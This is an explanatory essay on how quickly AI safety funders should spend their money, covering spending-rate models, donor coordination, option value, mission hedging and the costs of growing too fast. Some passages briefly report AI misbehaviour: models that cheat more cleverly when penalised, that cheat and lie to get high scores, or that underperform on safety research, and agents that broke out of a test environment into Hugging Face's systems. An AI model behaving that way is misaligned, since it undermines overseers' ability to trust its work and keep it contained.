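Here g is the weight on research. The exponent 0.3 inside the bracket makes the two imperfect substitutes, so a funder with plenty of research and almost no influence gains most from buying influence. If AGI arrives at time t, the chance that it goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

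Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀)))

The user sets k and S₀ by saying how steep the curve is and how likely success would be if AGI arrived this year. Below a certain level of preparedness extra work barely helps, then it helps a lot, and near the top it barely helps again. Finally, the funder wants the largest possible value of

U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−0.02t) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. The 2 percent discount stands for other disasters that could make the work useless. Leftover money appears nowhere in this objective.

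To find the best schedule, the funder compares three uses of each dollar. Keeping it, putting it into research and putting it into influence must all add the same amount to U, or moving money between them would help. For research the condition is

value of a dollar kept = value of a unit of research × 0.3x^(−0.7).

These values change over time, so a computer has to solve for them together with the three stocks. It searches for a path that begins with the given starting stocks and ends with no money left and with extra research or influence worth nothing. Cook and Corlouer added steps to avoid paths that are only locally best, but they warn that the method doesn't always find the best path overall.

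The model has an optional emergency phase called a fire alarm. When the alarm sounds, the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend a fixed fraction of its money before then. Being able to spend 10 percent over six months raised U by 36 percent, and being able to spend 20 percent over a year raised it by 56 percent. Surprisingly, having an alarm also made it best to spend faster before the alarm sounded.

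For these alarm results, Cook used smaller exponents in the emergency phase, 0.05 for research and 0.1 for influence, because he expected panic and secrecy to make money less productive. But the equations contain no constant that converts dollars into research, so changing the exponent makes the results depend on the unit of money. At $400 million a year, and before counting the effect of existing research, ordinary research spending is about 4.5 times as productive as emergency spending if money is measured in millions of dollars, and about 140 times as productive if it is measured in dollars. This problem doesn't affect the main results, which assume there is no alarm.

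### From 5 to 35 percent a year

The table shows the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030, followed in brackets by the estimated gain over spending 4 percent of capital every year. The difficulty levels correspond to a 25, 10 or 4 percent chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, and the success curve is flatter in the harder cases. For two of the hard cases, Cook and Corlouer give slightly different rates in different passages, so the table shows ranges.

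| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 6–8% (+6%) | 5–9% (+2%) |

Funders at the time were spending at most 3 percent. Open Philanthropy, for example, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, out of a share of its capital that Cook and Corlouer estimated at roughly $3 billion or more. Every rate in the table is above 3 percent, though for hard problems with long timelines, spending faster gains almost nothing.

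The hard row falls so steeply because of the S-shaped curve. A funder on the flat left end gains little from spending slightly more, so it does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part, if there is time. With a median of 2030, there isn't. For the same reason, a richer funder spends a larger share of its money. In Cook and Corlouer's comparison, a funder with $40 billion spent at a much higher rate than one with $400 million.

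The best schedule usually beats spending exactly what the capital earns by only 5 to 15 percent in relative terms. In a standard run U is about 0.32, roughly a one-in-three chance of success after discounting, so a 15 percent improvement is about 4 percentage points. That could still do an enormous amount of good, but having more money helps more. Starting with 50 percent more capital raised U by 22 percent, and starting with ten times as much roughly doubled it.

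The economist Charles Jones has studied how much a whole society facing AI risk should spend in total. Even a large total wouldn't settle the schedule, because a society could choose the right amount and still spend most of it too late.

A month after publication, Cook added a test that replaced nearly all the single guesses with probability distributions and looked for schedules that do well across many random draws. The best fixed spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. When the rate could change in 2030, the best choice was about 8 percent before and 6 percent after. Cook used few samples and calls the results preliminary, but they are still more useful than the 35 percent figure, which is far higher, for someone who doesn't know how hard AI safety is. The test allowed for an emergency phase, and Cook thinks this probably lowered the rates. It used the same returns before and after the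 alarm, so it avoided the problem with changing exponents.

### A patient funder among impatient ones

Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist whose work is often the starting point for arguments that philanthropists should invest for a long time, dropped the assumption of a single funder. *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (Trammell 2024) first models a funder who spends alone, forever, with no AGI date. Spending x in a year does x^(1−γ)/(1−γ) units of good, and returns diminish faster when γ is higher. At γ = 0.5 the good done grows with the square root of spending, and at γ = 1 the formula becomes a logarithm. Cook's exponents of 0.3 and 0.2 correspond to γ = 0.7 and 0.8.

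If investments earn r and the funder discounts the future at a rate δ, the best share of capital to spend each year never changes:

α = (rγ − r + δ) / γ

Trammell's δ measures impatience, but a constant hazard rate has the same effect on the formula, because it also shrinks the expected value of later spending by a steady proportion each year. With a 7 percent return and no other discounting, the formula gives these rates:

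| Hazard rate | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Always wait | 2% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 13% | 10% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 33% | 20% | 13.5% |

When the hazard rate equals the investment return, the funder spends what it earns, no matter how fast the returns to spending diminish. Otherwise, the faster they diminish, the closer the best spending rate is to 7 percent. At a 20 percent hazard rate, the best spending rate ranges from 13.5 to 33 percent depending on γ alone. In the top left corner, there is no best schedule because spending less today always looks better, and a funder who acted on this every year would never spend anything.

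Trammell then adds a second funder. Both pay for the same public good and earn the same return, but one discounts the future more heavily. In the equilibrium Trammell thinks most natural, this impatient funder pays for everything until its money runs out, and the patient funder starts spending only then. The patient funder waits because, by its own preferences, too much is already being spent early on. The impatient funder spends even faster than it would alone because it can count on the patient funder to cover the later years.

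His formulas give the date of the handover. Suppose γ is 1, an impatient funder has $900 million and discounts at 10 percent a year, and a patient funder has $100 million and discounts at 2 percent. The patient funder waits about 31 years. With equal budgets, it waits about 12 years.

If both funders also face a 10 percent hazard rate, their discount rates rise to 20 and 12 percent, and the patient funder's wait falls to 12 years in the unequal case and less than 4 in the equal one. Trammell's result is therefore not enough by itself to justify holding money for decades if a donor expects AGI soon. It does give a small donor some reason to wait if she thinks the large funders are spending too fast.

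Funders who can watch each other and respond can also sustain any feasible joint plan that both prefer to this equilibrium. But where they don't cooperate, Trammell finds that a legal minimum payout can be very costly to a patient funder. As its share of the total money approaches zero, the patient funder would give up almost its whole budget to escape the rule. This offers a less cynical explanation for some of the slow donor-advised funds that Reich complained about, though it doesn't distinguish patient owners from those who are just not giving.

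Funders with the same values can also behave like Trammell's pair if they disagree about facts. Cook's *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* lists several beliefs that would lower his preferred spending rate, including that AGI will arrive later, that opportunities will be better just before it arrives, and that there will be useful ways to spend money afterward. His preferred rate depends most on when he expects AGI. If he thought AGI was less likely than not this century, he would almost certainly want funders to spend less now.

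### People as well as money

A field can build up its workforce as well as its money. A researcher, for example, can work on AI safety directly or spend the time recruiting and training others. In 2020, Nuño Sempere, then a summer fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began a model of this choice with Trammell as his mentor. They wrote *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* to help the effective altruism movement decide where to put its capital and labour, a decision it was making mostly by intuition.

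Sempere (2020), in *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, models a movement that has two stocks, capital and labour, and must divide its labour between direct work and building the movement. He uses the same branch of mathematics that Cook and Corlouer later used. He looks for a balanced growth path, on which each quantity grows at a steady rate in the long run, and simulates how a movement would approach it over 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years. Those horizons are much less helpful to a funder who thinks the important decisions could be over by 2030 than to a movement that expects to last.

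An invented example shows how a nearer deadline changes the best schedule. Suppose AGI will arrive in exactly ten years, and a field of 100 people can grow by 20 percent a year if everyone recruits and nobody does research. If they all do research from the start, they complete 1,000 person-years. If they all recruit for the first four and a half years, they grow to 227 people and complete about 1,250 person-years of research by the deadline. They complete the most research by switching about five and a half years before the deadline, so with only three years left, they should all start research immediately.

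Dickens tried something similar when a reader asked about labour. He assumed that the field had 1 percent of the people it needed, that building capacity returned 20 percent a year, and that the median AGI date was 2050. The best plan was to build capacity until 2050 and only then put about 30 percent of each decade's labour into research. That version treated a researcher's labour as used up after a decade. When he let researchers keep working, with some retiring or quitting, the best plan was to spend three decades only building capacity before doing any research, though he wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly.

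These results are very sensitive to the 20 percent growth rate, which gives a break-even hazard rate of about 17 percent a year, compared with 6.5 percent for money invested at 7 percent. Delaying research is also different from delaying spending. Training programmes, salaries for new staff and grants to young organisations all cost money now, so a funder could accept Dickens's answer about labour and still have to raise its budget this year.

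### Why the answers differ so much

For a median AGI date eight to ten years away, Dickens gets a best spending rate of 5 percent a year, while Cook and Corlouer get 25 to 35 percent. The results differ partly because the models value leftover money differently and assume different growth rates. A fund that grows 20 percent a year and spends 25 percent shrinks by 5 percent a year, as does a fund that grows 5 percent and spends 10 percent. A foundation with ordinary investments therefore shouldn't simply adopt the 25 percent rate. When Cook and Corlouer assumed slower growth, the best spending rate fell, but it stayed above both the growth rate and the rate at which funders were spending.

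Their growth rate also includes money from new donors, as if it were interest on existing capital. In the model, spending a dollar today therefore means losing the new donations that dollar would have attracted. In reality, most new donors would turn up anyway, and their money would make later projects more crowded. Both points favour spending more of today's capital soon. Based on some preliminary experiments, Cook and Corlouer doubt that a better treatment of new donors would change much.

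The single-funder assumption has the same weakness on a larger scale. The percentages in the table are targets for the whole field, but a donor who controls a tenth of the money can't set the field's spending rate and has to guess what everyone else will do. That donor may want to spend much faster than the collective rate if the others underspend, or much more slowly if they overspend.

Cook and Corlouer built an alternate model in which a funder accumulates capacity, such as skills and trust, and converts it into work that is useful right away but soon goes out of date. In every case, the funder began spending capacity most heavily after the single most likely date for AGI. This looks absurd at first, because a plan to make the biggest effort once AGI has probably arrived would be a good reason to reject the model.

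The forecast uses a log-normal distribution, which rises quickly and has a long tail, so the most likely date for AGI falls well before the date by which it will probably have arrived. If the median is 2040 and there is a 75 percent chance of AGI by 2060, a log-normal curve starting in 2022 peaks around 2027, when the chance that AGI has already arrived is only about 13 percent. On that forecast, it is reasonable to make the biggest effort somewhat after 2027.

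The reason for the delay deserves more suspicion. They assumed that capacity grows by 40 percent a year at first and by 20 percent eventually, so waiting is better even at a high hazard rate. They also say that giving more weight to AGI in the next few years would raise spending at the start, and many forecasters now give it that weight.

The other inputs are just as old. Cook took his main AGI forecast from Metaculus, a forecasting site, where the median date was 2040 in October 2022. The shortest timeline in his table has a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2027 and a median of 2030, so the table doesn't cover a forecast as short as Lifland and colleagues'. Cook put the money available for AI safety at $4 billion, with a plausible range of $1 billion to $15 billion. More than half of the wealth behind that estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in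 November 2022. But 5 percent of the $370 billion that Ransohoff counted would be $18.5 billion, more than the top of Cook's range. In this model, shorter timelines and a larger fund both raise the best spending rate, but slower growth would lower it. Cook says he thought about each input for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". His code notebook is public, so a funder can replace his guesses with its own.

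New inputs wouldn't fix how these models treat growth. Dickens assumes that any amount of money turns into research instantly. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a $4 billion fund can go overnight from spending 3 percent a year ($120 million) to 30 percent ($1.2 billion). Returns diminish as the budget gets larger, but the model includes no penalty for the sudden increase, and the last dollar always does at least a little good. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that real funders lacked both people to vet grants and projects that could grow, and they suggest letting returns depend on how much the funder spent the year before. They left this out because it would make the model harder to use and perhaps impossible to solve.

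Suppose a budget can at most double each year without serious adjustment costs, and the best spending rate in a model without that limit is 24 percent. A funder now spending at 3 percent needs three years to reach that rate, so it should spend less next year than the model implies. But the limit also gives it a stronger reason to start growing at once, because it won't be able to catch up in a single year if the hazard rate turns out to be higher than it thought.

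## Reasons to hold money back

A funder that can't raise its budget quickly has good reason to start raising it now, but it still has to decide how much of its capital to keep. At a 10 percent hazard rate, waiting a year reduces a dollar's expected use by only about 4 percent, so even a modest improvement in later grants would justify waiting.

### Better knowledge later

Holding money back lets a funder choose after learning more. The gain from keeping that choice open is called option value, and it could be large in a young field where serious researchers disagree about which work helps. Suppose only one of two kinds of research will help, and nobody can yet tell which. A dollar does 3 units of good if spent on the right one and none otherwise, so spending now is worth 1.5 units per dollar on average. If the answer becomes clear within a year, a dollar kept until then does 3 units, provided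 the window is still open. Even with a hazard rate of 20 percent, meaning a 20 percent chance that the window closes during the year, waiting is worth 2.4 units per dollar on average.

But if nobody funds either kind of research this year, next year's funder will know no more than today's, and the kept dollar will be worth only 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 units. If the funder instead spends a tenth of its money now, half on each kind, and later puts the rest into whichever worked, it expects 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 3 = 2.31 units per dollar. That is almost as much as if it had learned the answer without spending anything. Manifund similarly argues against saving on the grounds that the more funders give now, the more grants they can evaluate afterward and learn from. In this example the funder should still keep 90 percent of its money, but only because it spends the other 10 percent finding out which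 kind works. It could also wait for other funders to run the experiments, but if they all wait, no one will run them.

Some knowledge also comes too late to use. A donor who waits to see whether AGI arrives in 2027 can still spend her money in later years if it doesn't, but if it does, she will find out only after she should have spent it.

A donor who pays into a donor-advised fund can decide later when to give and to which charity, but she can't use the money to back a candidate for office. Manifund's most prominent example of a good use for large sums is influencing elections, so a donor who might come to agree gives up a valuable option by using such a fund.

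### Work that is better done close to the danger

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examined when people should work on catastrophes that may be decades away in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). His main reason for working late is that people are nearsighted about the future. The further off a danger is, the less they know about the form it will take, and the more of their work will turn out to be aimed at the wrong thing. Four other considerations favour working early:

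- **Course setting.** Changing a field's direction is easier before people have built careers and institutions around the old one.
- **Self-improvement.** Someone who learns a skill early has more years in which to use it.
- **Growth.** Early recruits can bring in others.
- **Serial depth.** Some work is a long chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before, so hiring ten times as many people at the end can't make up for starting late.

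Ord concluded that people should put more of the following decade's effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on specific risks for later. That decade is now over. His reasoning supports doing the research now for someone who expects AGI in 2028, while someone who expects it in 2050 could still spend several years mostly building up the field.

Nearsightedness has been a problem in AI safety. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, describes a recent finding in a set of November lectures, published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). When developers penalise a model for cheating on its tasks, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Someone could have guessed this in 2014, but there was no such model to test it on.

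The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is another example of work that nobody could have done early. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let in three outside investigators for six days, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. But Stan reports that Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025. A donor who arrived in August could have paid for six days of work, but couldn't have produced experienced investigators whom OpenAI was willing to let in. Redwood might have managed without that grant, so the case only illustrates how late work can depend on early money.

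Serial depth is easiest to see in physical projects. Denkenberger, a commenter on Manifund's post, mentions growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. A crop takes a season to grow, however much the funder pays. Denkenberger expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher around the time AGI arrives, so he wants this kind of protection in place well before then.

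### Buying research from AI

If AI can soon do a researcher's work at a fiftieth of today's cost, a dollar kept until then will buy fifty times as much research, before counting investment returns. A funder that saw a 90 percent chance of being too late would still expect five times as much research from waiting. This is the strongest reason to save, and much of MacAskill's case depends on it.

The case for waiting doesn't apply equally to every problem. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider many challenges, including AI takeover, extreme concentrations of power, the treatment of digital minds and the governance of space. They ask when people can leave such problems to aligned superintelligence, meaning superintelligent AI that reliably does what its developers intend. People can't do so if a problem arises before such AI exists, or if the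 best chance to act comes earlier. The clearest example is aligning the AI in the first place, which is the problem most AI safety funders are trying to solve.

The fiftyfold gain also shrinks quickly if people still do part of the work. Suppose they must do a tenth of each project, such as choosing the question and checking the answer, and AI does the rest at a fiftieth of the cost. The project then costs 0.1 + 0.9/50 = 0.118 of what it costs now, so money goes about 8.5 times as far. Even if AI labour were free, the gain would be only tenfold. People who could do the remaining tenth would be very scarce, and a funder would have to start training them years ahead.

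Safety research done by AI may well need a lot of checking. According to Christiano and Wiblin, current training methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. If a funder pays for safety research by such a model, the funder may get papers that only look convincing. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A later model may well do better, but a funder who is saving to buy safety research needs AI to become good at that particular work soon enough.

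*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reviews a dispute about how soon it will be possible to hire AIs to do research. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more in research spending than the last, and they estimate that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is similar to mathematics, where, by his account, models went from failing to add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 88 hours. The slow forecast is compatible with saving, since the money keeps growing while there is still time to spend it. Patel's forecast is harder for a saver, because AIs could be hired to do research sooner but there might be very little time to use them.

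A foundation would also need computers to run these AI researchers. If it waited until an intelligence explosion was under way to buy chips, it would be bidding against the AI companies when they valued chips most. The companies might also keep their strongest models for themselves. A foundation could sign contracts for computing power and access to models in advance, but that would mean committing money early.

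MacAskill accepts part of this. He distinguishes ordinary giving from spending now that makes later giving faster and more effective, and says the second kind "will often actually look the best". Manifund replies that ordinary grants mostly have that effect already, since a young organisation needs time to work out what it is doing and earn people's trust. If so, the two sides agree about much of this year's spending.

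They still disagree about what the saved money is for. In the comments, the post's author, Carol N, explains that MacAskill sees a very wide range of possible futures even if humanity survives, so he cares more about reaching the best of them than about preventing extinction. Denkenberger quotes Mowshowitz, who finds the plan "bonkers" because he thinks that by the time the money is released, either everything will be lost or people will be winning and have plenty of funding. That leaves out the case MacAskill worries about, in which people survive but are heading for a much worse future than they could have had. A donor concerned mainly with extinction has much less reason to save for that case.

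### If the catastrophe does not come soon

Mowshowitz tells readers to prepare both for the world to "go crazy in 2027" and for 2029 to arrive with things looking mostly normal. A funder that has spent everything by then would have no money for the second case, and the organisations it built would have staff and rent to pay but no income.

Suppose a funder has $120 million at the end of 2026, and a research group costs $4 million a year. A new group does 1 unit of good in its first year, while it is still hiring, and 2 units in each later year. The funder can pay for thirty groups in 2027 and then close, or for ten groups from 2027 through 2029. The table shows how much good each plan does, ignoring investment returns.

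| Plan | Window closes at the end of 2027 | Open through 2029, no other funders | Open through 2029, others take over the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything in 2027 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Spend evenly over three years | 10 | 50 | 50 |

If no other funders step in, the two plans do equally well at a 50 percent chance that the window closes at the end of 2027. That is the middle of the range Lifland and colleagues gave for AI that can automate all white-collar work. A donor who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's panel should clearly spread the money out.

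If other donors take over the thirty groups in 2028, as in the last column, the first funder can't claim credit for everything the groups do from then on, because those donors would have spent their money on something anyway. Suppose they would have started thirty new groups, which would have done 30 units of good in 2028, compared with 60 from the experienced groups. The first funder gets credit for the difference of 30 units in 2028, and for nothing from 2029 on, because the new groups would have caught up by then. Even with only this credit, spending everything in 2027 is better in both scenarios if the funder is sure that others will take over. If there is an even chance that they will, spending everything is better whenever the chance of an early close is above 20 percent.

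A funder can also keep a smaller reserve, just enough for its groups to look for other support or close in an orderly way, but even that is expensive. If the funder guarantees each group six months' costs, it can afford twenty groups in 2027 instead of thirty.

### Money that other funders will bring

Whether other donors will be giving in 2028 therefore matters about as much as when AGI arrives. Chen, who works at Manifund, expects a lot of new money. In *About me and Manifund*, he puts 2025 spending on frontier AI at $100 billion to $500 billion, and spending on AI safety at roughly a thousandth of that. Frontier spending has been growing two- to fivefold a year, and he expects safety spending to grow faster. For comparison, he puts climate spending on the order of $10 billion a year. Some of the growth has already happened. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient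 Giving expects Good Ventures to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026. Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of whom could give billions.

A dollar given before most of a field's money arrives may do much more good than one given later. How much more depends on how fast the number of good projects grows. Suppose other funders' spending quadruples over three years while the number of good projects doubles, so money per project doubles. If the good each project does grows with the square root of its funding, an additional dollar will then do 71 percent as much good as it does today. If it grows with the logarithm, an additional dollar will do 50 percent as much. A dollar invested at 7 percent a year grows to $1.23 in three years, so saving it would do only 87 or 61 percent as much good as spending it now, even with no risk of losing the chance to act. If good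 projects also quadruple, money per project stays the same and this reason to spend early disappears.

For this reason, building organisations that can use later money may be one of the best uses of money now. In *The Flood*, Leicht writes that only a handful of advocacy organisations in American AI policy are in a position to use the coming wealth. New donors could overfund those few and provoke a backlash, or hold off altogether. He wants people to build a wider range of groups before the money arrives, much as Egyptian farmers dug channels before the Nile flooded.

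An early donor still shouldn't assume that the newcomers will pay for everything. As Stan points out, the next wave of money comes largely from shares in the two companies whose systems many grantees examine. Shareholders may be glad to fund technical research but less willing to fund campaigns to restrict those companies. A donor whose fortune comes from elsewhere could reasonably keep money for work that the new donors avoid. Like the second funder in Trammell's model, she has a reason to be patient, but hers comes from having different priorities and doesn't depend on her discount rate.

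### When the money depends on AI shares

A donor who decides to wait can invest the money in AI shares, which tend to be worth most if AI advances quickly. That may be when the donor most needs money, so the shares have an appeal beyond their average return. Investors call this mission hedging.

Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. The value of AI shares is multiplied by 1.7 if progress is fast and by 0.5 if it is slow, so their average return is 10 percent. Bonds return 10 percent either way. If a dollar does 3 units of good in the fast case and 1 in the slow case, a dollar invested in AI shares does (1.7 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) / 2 = 2.8 units of good on average, and a dollar invested in bonds does 2.2. The dollar in shares does 27 percent more good than the dollar in bonds, even though the average return is the same.

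This works only if there is still time to spend the money in the fast case. It also depends on what other donors hold. If most of them own AI shares too, the field will have plenty of money when progress is fast and very little when it is slow. Suppose a dollar then does 1 unit of good in the fast case and 3 in the slow one. The shares are now worth 1.6 units, and the bonds are still worth 2.2. So a donor might want AI shares if she were the only funder, but bonds given what other donors own.

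Other AI safety funders also seem heavily exposed to AI. In questions he wrote for an AI safety strategy summit in October 2026 and published that November with comments from about five people, Chen asked how a crash at the leading companies would affect safety funders. Besides the companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation, he suspected that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety, were heavily exposed. One commenter said the Anthropic employees they had talked to thought an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy, though the commenter wasn't sure this was true. If it is, a donor who swaps AI shares for a broad stock index gets less protection than she might expect.

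The commenters disagreed about how much a crash would matter. The one who thought funding would be worth much less afterward assumed that a crash means slower AI. Another similarly thought a crash probably implies that recursive self-improvement is much less imminent, but asked whether China would stall too. Chen mostly agreed but gave a counterexample in which the government shuts down Anthropic in favour of another company's AI. Anthropic's donors would then be much poorer, and the danger might be as great as before.

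Financial trouble could have the same effect. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* argues that AI companies bring in only a small fraction of the revenue they need to cover their spending, and puts their new debt in 2026 at $570 billion. Competition is also pushing prices down, with some discounts reaching 75 percent. Models could keep improving while their makers go broke, and then Stan would be right to fear that the money for scrutinising AI will disappear when people need it most. If the crash came because progress had stalled, the work would be less urgent, but the groups that funders had built would still need to pay salaries. That is the case in the table where the window stays open and nobody else pays.

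An investor can lose an AI fortune without a general crash. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, turned a few hundred million dollars into more than $20 billion in under two years, according to Newcomer's *The Abrupt Fall of Situational Awareness Is a Warning Sign*. Then its core holdings fell by about 30 percent. Because the fund had borrowed to invest, its lenders demanded cash, and in July 2026 it had to sell all its public shares. Those shares were still worth far more than a year earlier, so a foundation that owned them without debt could have kept them. A funder that plans to hold AI shares for a few years should at least not borrow against them.

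Selling some of the shares is the simplest protection. Donors who can't sell yet might want to bet against the same companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 456* announced a new market, MNX, where people can sell futures representing AI company shares, but it is probably too small to protect billions of dollars.

Saving would have protected donors' money from the collapse of FTX only if they had first moved it out of the company. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* suggests that if people had listened to Trammell's case for saving, they might have put much of the FTX money aside, but anything left in the company's shares and tokens would have vanished anyway. An Anthropic employee who wants to give in 2030 faces the same choice once she is free to sell. She can move her money out of Anthropic and still wait four years to give it.

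## How a budget that grows too fast loses value

A donor who decides to spend soon can still lose much of the value of her money by raising her budget too fast. Any large budget has diminishing returns, but growing too fast adds adjustment costs that she could have avoided by taking more time to hire and plan. Some spending also does harm, for instance by provoking opponents or drawing staff away from better work, so the last dollar spent can have negative value.

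Diminishing returns and adjustment costs are hard to tell apart because a budget that grows fast soon becomes large as well. Gurara, Kpodar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Capacity to Absorb Public Investment*, tried to separate them using data on 3,322 road projects in 99 developing countries. The cost of a given length of road began to rise once a government's total investment reached about 10 percent of GDP, or about 7 percent in countries that manage investment badly. Growth in investment also mattered, as an increase from 8 to 15 percent of GDP went with a 38 percent rise in unit costs in the least efficient countries, but only a 3 percent rise in more efficient ones.

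That comparison still mixes speed with size a little, since 15 percent is high however slowly a country gets there. But the gap between 38 and 3 percent suggests that well-run institutions can avoid most of the cost. Ethiopia is an example of what goes wrong where institutions are less well run. Its public investment rose from about 5 percent of GDP in the early 1990s to 16 percent in 2016, and its average cost overrun rose from 58 percent in 2010 to 76 percent in 2016. In about 92 percent of the projects with rising costs, the cause was an incomplete or changed design, because people had started building before they finished planning.

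### Why hurrying costs more

The economist Edith Penrose gave the classic explanation in her 1959 theory of how firms grow. A firm's managers know its people and how it works, and the firm can't hire that knowledge from outside. New managers have to learn it from existing ones, who then have less time to run the firm. If the firm takes on too many people at once, its current work suffers and it usually has to slow down afterward.

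Economists call this the Penrose effect. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* tests for it among Japanese multinationals that entered American industries. In industries where much of the knowledge was tacit, meaning hard to write down, rapid growth in one period reduced growth in the next. The same was true in highly globalised and unionised industries, so tacit knowledge may not be the whole explanation. The result is still worrying for grantmakers, because knowing which research proposals are promising is highly tacit.

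Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, apply a similar idea to anything an organisation must build up over time, such as research skill or a good reputation. They compare it to water in a bathtub, which takes time to rise even with the tap fully open. They call the loss of efficiency from hurrying "time compression diseconomies". Business students, for example, may not learn as much in one year as in two, even if the school doubles every input except time. Crash research programmes also tend to achieve less than programmes that spend the same total over a longer period, and Dierickx and Cool cite two studies from the 1960s in support.

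Dierickx and Cool link this to what economists call convex adjustment costs, which rise faster than the rate of growth. If doubling a budget wastes a certain amount, quadrupling it in the same time wastes much more than three times that amount. They don't claim that everything works this way, and some things a funder might want are available almost immediately.

### A two-year example

Suppose a funder spends 100 a year, and every dollar it spends does one unit of good unless the budget is growing. When the budget grows by a fraction g, the funder loses

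0.25 × g² × the previous year's budget.

Doubling the budget (g = 1) loses 25 units, and quadrupling it (g = 3) loses 225. The rule and the figure of 0.25 are invented. The table compares three ways to grow over two years.

| Plan | Useful work in year one | Useful work in year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 400, then 400 | 175 | 400 | 575 for 800 spent |
| Spend 200, then 400 | 175 | 350 | 525 for 600 spent |
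| Spend 300, then 500 | 200 | 467 | 667 for 800 spent |

Quadrupling the budget at once costs 200 more than doubling it twice and produces 50 more units of useful work, all in year two, so each extra unit costs 4. In year one the two plans produce the same amount of useful work, although quadrupling costs twice as much. Under this rule the funder can get at most 200 units in the first year, by spending 300. Spending more than that reduces the total, because the newcomers use up too much of the time of people who were already doing good work.

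Paying 4 dollars for 1 unit of good can still be right if the money has no better use. Suppose the funder that doubled twice saves its extra 200 for year three and raises its budget from 400 to 600. It loses 25 units to adjustment and gains 175, compared with the 50 it would have gained by quadrupling at once. Waiting is therefore better unless the window, if still open in year two, has more than a 71 percent chance of closing before year three. A donor who is nearly sure that year two will be decisive should pay 4 for 1, unless a dollar would do more than a quarter of a unit of good in another cause.

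But if the window closes after year one, the extra 200 buys nothing, since both plans yield 175 units of work by then. Under this rule, a donor who expects the end within a year has no reason to quadruple her budget and only a weak reason to triple it. A donor determined to spend 800 over the two years should spend 300 and then 500, which does 92 units more good than spending 400 twice.

All of this depends on the invented 0.25. If the figure were 0.05, the extra 200 would buy 170 units of useful work, and quadrupling the budget at once would look quite reasonable. A funder therefore needs some idea of how quickly the things it pays for can grow.

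### How much aid a country can use

Foreign aid donors have faced a similar question about whole countries. In 2002 President Bush announced the Millennium Challenge Account, an American programme meant to grow to $5 billion a year within three years, for perhaps twenty poor countries with relatively good policies. Clemens and Radelet (2003), in *Absorptive Capacity*, asked whether each of those countries could use about $250 million more a year.

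Clemens and Radelet define a country's absorptive capacity as the level of aid beyond which returns fall below an acceptable minimum, which works like a funding bar. A country reaches this level well before its saturation point, where more aid adds nothing. Studies of aid and economic growth implied saturation points between 15 and 45 percent of GDP. One study's results implied about 19 percent for a country with poor policies and institutions and 43 percent for one with good ones. Clemens and Radelet warn that these estimates are too rough to guide policy in any single country, but the estimates do suggest that capacity depends heavily on who receives the money.

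They concluded that most of the likely recipients could cope. *The Millennium Challenge Account*, a related working paper, adds the condition that donors deliver the money effectively, and delivery turned out to be the hard part. In *Testimony Before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs* (2007), a witness defended the programme against the charge that it couldn't spend the money it already had, but agreed that it was moving too slowly. Hewko (2010), in *Millennium Challenge Corporation*, found that the agency in charge had overestimated how many local officials could design programmes, buy goods and services, and manage the finances. He wanted training to start much earlier, and thought the agency's own approval and reporting rules were too onerous.

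Fast growth doesn't always do great damage. In *Too much and too fast*, Presbitero examined World Bank projects approved in 80 countries between 1970 and 2007. Projects were less likely to succeed when a government was rapidly raising its investment, but the effect was fairly small, especially in poor countries with little capital. Roads and aid also differ greatly from AI safety research, for which fast-growing science budgets are a closer comparison.

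### People who are hard to add

Research groups can rent offices and buy computers within weeks, but they need much longer to find the people who make the money useful. These people are scarce in different ways.

The most obvious shortage is of researchers. Some experts from neighbouring fields can switch quickly, but they still have to learn which problems are worth working on and which approaches have already failed. A funder can attract more people by raising pay, but the cost per additional person rises faster than the salary. Suppose a field has 100 researchers earning $200,000 each, and a 10 percent raise for everyone attracts five more. The payroll rises from $20 million to $23.1 million, so each new researcher costs the field $620,000 while earning $220,000.

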